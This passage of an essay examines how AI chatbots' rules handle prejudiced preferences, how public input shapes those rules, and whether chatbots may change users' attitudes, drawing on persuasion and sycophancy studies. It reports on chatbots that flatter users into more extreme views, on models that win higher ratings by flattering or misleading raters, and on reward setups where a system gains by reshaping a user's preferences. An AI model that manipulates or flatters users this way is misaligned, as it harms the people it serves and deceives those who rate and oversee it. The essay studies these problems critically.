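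Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties or helping a group to seize illegitimate and extreme power. For most other requests, Claude is supposed to weigh benefits against harms, and the considerations include equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. A business that uses Claude can't make it demean the customers it talks to, but the families get less definite protection when somebody else asks about them. Besides limiting outputs, the constitution filters stated motives. Claude is supposed to refuse even ordinary help, such as advice on whittling a knife, to someone who says he wants the knife so he can kill his sister.

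Both companies have asked the public for help with their rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot and could submit their own. The organisers removed submissions that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive or off-topic. This was a narrow input filter, because someone who submitted a hateful principle could still vote on all the others.

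The organisers then favoured principles that appealed to both of the opinion groups their software found in the votes, scoring each principle by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A principle with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, while one with 70% in each scores 0.49 and ranks higher, despite its lower average support. This gives each group something close to a veto. But the software groups people by their votes, not their ethnicity, so a minority with few participants might not have its own group. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as good at language and mathematics. This is encouraging, though the moderators had already removed the hateful proposals.

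OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Staff turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. A September 2025 update included several of the changes.

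OpenAI required participants to read English but reports no test for hostile attitudes, and it looked for preferences that participants shared. It exercised control mainly at the end, when internal reviewers could reject what participants seemed to want. Changes were least likely at the top level of authority, which includes the ban on hateful content. The limit therefore falls mainly on which rules can result from the process. This protects minorities if the sample happens to be hostile to them, but it also gives the company the last word. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI's behaviour, but that is a lot to expect from 1,000 people who never saw the final wording.

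Personalisation could reduce the need for one set of rules. Kirk and colleagues have proposed three tiers, in which governments prohibit certain outputs, companies add their own restrictions, and each user adjusts the rest. This limits outputs without filtering anybody's preferences. Frank could have a blunt assistant and Harriet a pious one. OpenAI follows a similar principle in ChatGPT, where personalisation may change only the lowest level of rules.

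The arrangement works well for preferences about one's own assistant. The families don't use Frank's assistant, so only the upper tiers help them. The top tier also depends on the government that sets it. Where the law persecutes a minority, a system that treats the law as fixed could pass that persecution on to every user.

### Who has the authority to set the limit?

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors give power to whoever sets them, but they do not say who that should be. They add, fairly, that ordinary training already gives the same power to whoever chooses the raters.

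Rawls's answer in *Political Liberalism* (1993) was that political principles need a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, meaning those willing to live with others as free and equal people on fair terms. The principles needn't satisfy people who reject others' equal standing. Rawls expected every free society to include such people and thought it had to limit their influence. The philosopher Jonathan Quong develops the point by arguing that unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary rights of citizenship, but that those rights don't include undermining the freedom and equality of others. Frank would still be entitled to a vote, a warm flat and help with his recipes, but his contempt for the families would not count as an objection to a rule that protects them.

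Frank could complain that this argument excludes him by defining him as unreasonable. Quong largely accepts that the theory is addressed to people who already believe in free and equal citizenship, and he doesn't try to convert the rest. This is honest, but it gives a company little to say to users who don't share that belief. The label "unreasonable" also covers fewer people than it might seem to, because a high RWA score doesn't make anyone unreasonable in Rawls's sense. Harriet can want tough policing and full churches while regarding the families as her equals.

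The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that majorities should settle disputes about rights, because people who sincerely believe in rights disagree about what those rights are, and voting respects everyone's opinion equally. Giving the question to judges doesn't avoid a vote, since judges vote too. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges because both have to apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw. On Waldron's view, this comparison should worry AI companies, because their staff decide what counts as demeaning but, unlike judges, are not publicly appointed and have no duty to hear both sides.

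Waldron's argument supports elected legislatures in societies that broadly respect rights. It gives much weaker support to unelected paid raters, who may include none of the families. It also supports a right to be heard more than a right to get one's way. The Americans who told PRRI that they would strip dangerous citizens of their citizenship can reasonably expect a chatbot to explain their position accurately and help them write to their representatives. The company can offer that help and still have the chatbot refuse to write that a minority is filthy.

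Critics on the right have a particular reason to distrust limits on "authoritarian" preferences, since the word can become a label for political opponents. East Germany's rulers used a similar label when they called the Berlin Wall an anti-fascist protection rampart. The same habit could do damage at an AI company without any sinister intent. Staff who mostly share one political outlook could come to see their opponents' ordinary views on immigration or policing as symptoms of authoritarianism. The F-scale's inventors did something similar, despite their scientific training and good intentions.

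Rules about conduct are less open to this abuse than judgments about people. West Germany's 1949 constitution lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that try to destroy the democratic order, and in its first seventy years the court banned only two. The parties could defend themselves, and the court had to give public reasons. A published rule against demeaning a minority has some of the same advantages, because anyone can check whether it protects evangelical Christians as well as Muslims. OpenAI's document uses Christians in one of its examples.

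The opposite worry is that a company anxious to look neutral will fail to protect minorities from the majority. A chatbot could answer the question about the flats by reporting that some people blame landlords and others say the families are idle. That answer would offend fewer of the 100 raters than either of the original answers, but it would treat an insult as one side of a debate. A company can stay neutral between political parties and still have its chatbot affirm that the families are of equal worth and report what the landlords actually did.

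Some requests raise both worries. Under OpenAI's rule, a model should decline to argue for interning people because of their religion, race or identity, as when a user asks for all the reasons to put Christians into camps. But the rule doesn't list immigration status, and more than a third of Americans favoured internment camps for immigrants who are in the country illegally. If a user asks for the best case for those camps, a model that refuses takes sides on a live political question, while one that agrees helps to argue for locking up a vulnerable group. More careful wording would settle what the model should do, but neither choice would be neutral.

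### Standards for the job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than follow people's preferences. They think everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree on those standards. They object to adding up preferences because the result may not reflect what is good for people or morally acceptable, because doing so gives people reasons to misreport what they prefer, and because the approach suits one all-purpose system better than the many different ones people use.

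In the town, raters would then judge whether an answer meets the standards of a good housing adviser, who gives accurate information and treats applicants alike even if the neighbours dislike them. Frank's preference for the disparaging answer would be irrelevant. The approach filters out hostile preferences without anyone having to identify them.

But a role's standards can be bad. From 1924 until 1950, the code of ethics of the main American association of estate agents told members not to bring people into a neighbourhood if their race would lower property values there. An AI system built to meet the profession's standards in 1930 would have kept Black families out, and most of the people with a say at the time might have called that good practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would require all the relevant parties to agree on the standards, and Black families would have refused these. But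 the hostile neighbours could refuse too, and then there might be no agreement at all. To give the families a veto and the neighbours only a hearing, someone has to judge that being shut out of a home is a better reason to refuse than disliking who lives next door. That judgment is sound, but it comes from a principle of equal standing that the negotiators need before they start.

The families also need a practical way to take part. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites research by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged American groups discussed rules for AI and arrived at different ones from the developers'. Li recommends involving affected groups but warns that this puts the work on them, and that the results may depend on whether a community has the organisations to do it. The town's residents may have an association that meets every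 month, while the families may work nights, speak little of the local language and have a landlord who could be at the meeting.

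## May an AI try to change these attitudes?

A rule against demeaning answers protects the immigrant families from the chatbot, but Frank still wants them to stay in the worst flats. A company that refuses to serve this wish, and can't reliably identify it in its data, might try to weaken it instead. A few minutes with a chatbot can already change some of the beliefs behind such wishes. Chatbots have had less lasting success in changing feelings, and they can also make attitudes worse.

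### What a conversation can do

Much of the recent work builds on an experiment about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory they accepted and their evidence for it. Most then discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to talk them out of it, while a control group chatted about something else. Belief fell by about a fifth among those who discussed their theory. Perhaps many believers had never heard a good reply to their particular evidence. Many psychologists had instead thought that people hold such theories to meet psychological needs, which would make evidence useless.

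In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried the method on 1,224 Americans who held antisemitic conspiracy beliefs, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Belief fell by 16% compared with a control group. It changed much less in another group that only read a notice calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, so participants probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. On average, the conversation didn't make people feel more favourable towards Jews, but it raised favourability by 7 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 who had started with an unfavourable view. A month later, a direct comparison of the groups found no significant difference in these people's feelings.

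Other researchers have tried to change feelings directly. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 American partisans, using chatbots that played a typical member of the other party. In one, Democrats who had talked to a "Republican" chatbot for five minutes felt much warmer towards Republicans than Democrats who had debated cats versus dogs. In another, 67% of partisans who had talked to a chatbot from the other party chose to talk to a real supporter of that party rather than spend three minutes contemplating their own death, compared with 61% of the control group.

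In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had 658 white Americans talk to GPT-4o. Two versions of the chatbot argued that immigrants from Latin America share an American identity. Participants who talked to these versions became less inclined to see the immigrants as a separate group and said they were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. Neither version significantly changed beliefs about diversity or the number of people who signed up for news from charities that help immigrants. However, the researchers excluded people who couldn't say what the chatbot had mainly argued. That removed a quarter of one of these two groups and a third of the other, but only 2% of the control group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

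Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, mainly on ordinary policy questions. In experiments with 6,923 people, recent models were more persuasive than crowd workers, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026.

| Experiment | What changed, in points out of 100 | Straight afterwards | Later |
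|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024), first study | Belief in a conspiracy theory | −17 | No significant fading after two months |
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in an antisemitic conspiracy theory | −13 | About half left after a month |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats only | Warmth towards the other party | +10 | +1 after a week, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy | +13 | +2 after five to ten months |

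Changes in beliefs about specific claims lasted best. Someone who learns why a claim is false can remember the reason, but further news about opponents can weaken new warmth towards them. Opinions on policy seem to fall in between, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

These trials measured beliefs, warmth and willingness to help, not RWA or SDO. They give some reason to think a chatbot could correct Harriet's mistaken belief that the families bring crime, but little reason to think it could stop Frank wanting to stay above them. Changes in opinion also may not predict changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues say earlier work found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour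 can be unrelated.

### How chatbots can make attitudes worse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against conspiracy theories. They found that people do not inherently resist a misleading model more than an informative one, but that later corrections undid the damage. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

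Users can't be relied on to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, both kinds were about equally persuasive, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect a lie.

A chatbot can also reinforce attitudes without anyone intending it, by agreeing too readily with its users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Agreeable chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. If Frank complains about the families, he would probably prefer a chatbot that agrees with him.

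The effect may extend to personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with an agreeable model made them less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right.

The best evidence against this worry comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They point out that the experiments on quarrels compared agreeable chatbots with less agreeable ones, not with having no chatbot, and that ordinary models had no effect in the experiments on political views. In their own experiment, 1,500 people made 30 kinds of decisions, including investments, gifts and support for public policies. An ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet it brought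 the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that it would push those choices further apart. Even a version instructed to be more agreeable didn't push them further apart than having no AI did.

Their explanation is that even a flattering answer usually contains something the user hadn't thought of. This is reassuring for new decisions, but less so for old grudges, since few of the 30 tasks resembled one. Repeated use may also matter. Researchers at Penn State and MIT followed 38 people who used a chatbot for two weeks, and report that stored personal details can make a chatbot more likely to mirror its user's views.

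### Harriet before and after

The way a system is trained also gives reason to expect unwanted influence. If developers reward a system for satisfying people's preferences, it can score better by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of software that selects social media posts to get clicks. The software can learn to change people so that their clicks become more predictable.

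*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a person's reward function, meaning how much they value each outcome, depends partly on what the AI system does. Here is a version of the paper's main example, with illustrative numbers.

Harriet's assistant chooses her local news for two weeks. It can send her the usual mix or only alarming stories about immigrants. At the start, she values a week of the usual mix at 5 and a week of alarming stories at 1. After one week of alarming stories, she would value a week of the usual mix at 2 and another week of alarming stories at 10.

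| Who judges | Usual mix for two weeks | Alarming stories for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet as she was at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Harriet after a week of alarm | 2 + 2 = 4 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Harriet as she is each week | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

The earlier Harriet prefers the usual mix and the later Harriet prefers alarm. A system that adds up her satisfaction week by week chooses alarm, by 11 to 10. Over ten weeks the totals would be 91 to 50, so the gain from changing her grows as the system plans further ahead.

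Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics in their own example doesn't show which changes are improvements. The same is true of Harriet's case. When the assistant sends her alarming stories, it seems obvious that the earlier Harriet should decide. But if it arranges tea with the families instead, and she dislikes the first week and then comes to enjoy the visits, the later Harriet looks like the better judge, even though all the numbers are the same.

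They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts, and find drawbacks in all of them. A system that follows Harriet's earlier judgment protects her from the alarming stories. But under the same rule, a system that learned Frank's preferences while he was hostile could have an incentive to keep him hostile. A system that follows Harriet's later judgment can do anything to her as long as she ends up pleased. Ordinary chatbot training resembles this rule because raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering or misleading them. Planning only one week ahead would protect Harriet from the alarming stories, but it would favour clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later.

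The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person prefers the result to inaction. It forbids both the alarming stories and the tea, and in many cases it allows no action.

Philosophers have the same difficulty with people who change by themselves. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could become a rich banker with a banker's tastes. As an artist he rates the banker's life at 0.3 out of 1, but as a banker he would rate it at 1. Judging by his present tastes ignores what he would come to think, while judging by his future ones ignores his interest in what kind of person he becomes. Voorhoeve adds that it matters how the change happens, such as whether someone coerced him. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI training, arguing that a system should follow some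 changes in moral preferences and perhaps ignore others, so developers need to understand what caused each change.

These arguments are mostly about what is good for the person who changes, but the main reason to change Frank is that the families would be better off. That would be true even if he didn't approve of the change before or after it. It is a real reason to try, but it could also justify manipulating him, so the company still needs a rule about methods.

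### Which influence is acceptable?

One plausible rule is that an AI may change people's attitudes with true information, in ways they could endorse. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose something similar in *Constructive Alignment*: people should be able to endorse the change on reflection, sound evidence should support it, and there should be limits on manipulation. Under this rule, a chatbot could tell Harriet that burglaries have fallen. Telling her treats her as someone who can weigh evidence, and she would probably rather know.

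An AI's answers should be fair as well as true, because every alarming story about immigrants could be accurate and still give a one-sided picture. In the experiments on political views, the agreeable chatbots made people more extreme mainly by presenting facts from one side. A fair answer about a burglary would also give the overall burglary rate.

The amount of information matters too. The unrestricted models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models' messages to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and persuaded no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Few people can assess 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so even true claims might persuade through their number alone.

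"Could endorse" is vague, but a practical test is whether people would object if they knew what the chatbot was trying to do. Jeboda and colleagues told participants the study was about how people talk to chatbots, and hid the chatbot's instructions. That may be reasonable in an experiment, but a company that did the same to its customers would probably fail the test. Rabb and colleagues suggest being open about a debunking chatbot's goals, partly because conspiracy believers might otherwise see it as part of the conspiracy.

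Some people object to deliberate influence on this scale even when it is honest and benign. Russell quotes the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, which says people should shape technologies instead of letting technologies shape them. Harriet's sister is only one voice among many when she talks Harriet out of a prejudice. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and a few people at one company could decide what it argues to all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to AI suppliers in this way, even if everyone had equal access to the models. The effects of one conversation mostly fade, but an assistant that people use every day can keep repeating the same arguments.

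A company can't avoid the problem by refusing to influence anyone. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral. If Harriet asks why the families live in the worst flats, an accurate answer may soften her view, a disparaging one may harden it, and a refusal may make her think there is something to hide. The ordinary model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment changed people's choices without being told to.

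But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify a campaign to change users' attitudes. A company can choose the answer about the flats because it is accurate and useful, and accept that it may change some minds. Rewarding the chatbot for lowering users' RWA or SDO scores would be different, because it could then be rewarded for any method that lowered them. The objection about scale is convincing against that kind of training, but much weaker against answering Harriet's question.

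### If the makers held the opposite politics

Many people who dislike prejudice might approve of a company letting its chatbot soften any attitude its staff consider harmful. But a rival whose staff think that sympathy for immigrants is endangering the country could use the same rule, and much the same tools, to reduce that sympathy. Jeboda and colleagues tested a third version of their chatbot that stressed conflicts between white Americans and Latin American immigrants, using instructions of the same structure and length. They report no significant rise in "us and them" thinking among its users, but a more persuasive model might cause one.

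People on both sides have more reason to accept a rule that requires accurate, fairly selected information and forbids hidden attempts to persuade. Both companies would then have to give Harriet the burglary figures, whichever side the figures embarrassed. The corrections wouldn't always favour the left either. In one experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats badly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products, while Republicans judged Democrats fairly accurately. A chatbot that corrected only Republicans' mistakes would break the rule.

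The companies would still disagree about which facts are relevant, and their users couldn't easily catch them cheating. Outsiders would need to see the chatbot's instructions and test whether it corrects each side's errors as readily as the other's.

A company can still have its chatbot treat the families as equals, because that limits only what the chatbot writes. Secretly reshaping Frank's wishes would mean exercising power over him, and the company should expect people it distrusts to have the same power.

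Consent makes more influence acceptable. Someone who is ashamed of a prejudice could ask an assistant to challenge it every week. Rabb and colleagues have a public website where people can choose to argue with a debunking chatbot. Frank is unlikely to do either. If he asks about the flats, the assistant can tell him what the landlords did, but he may still want the families to stay where they are.
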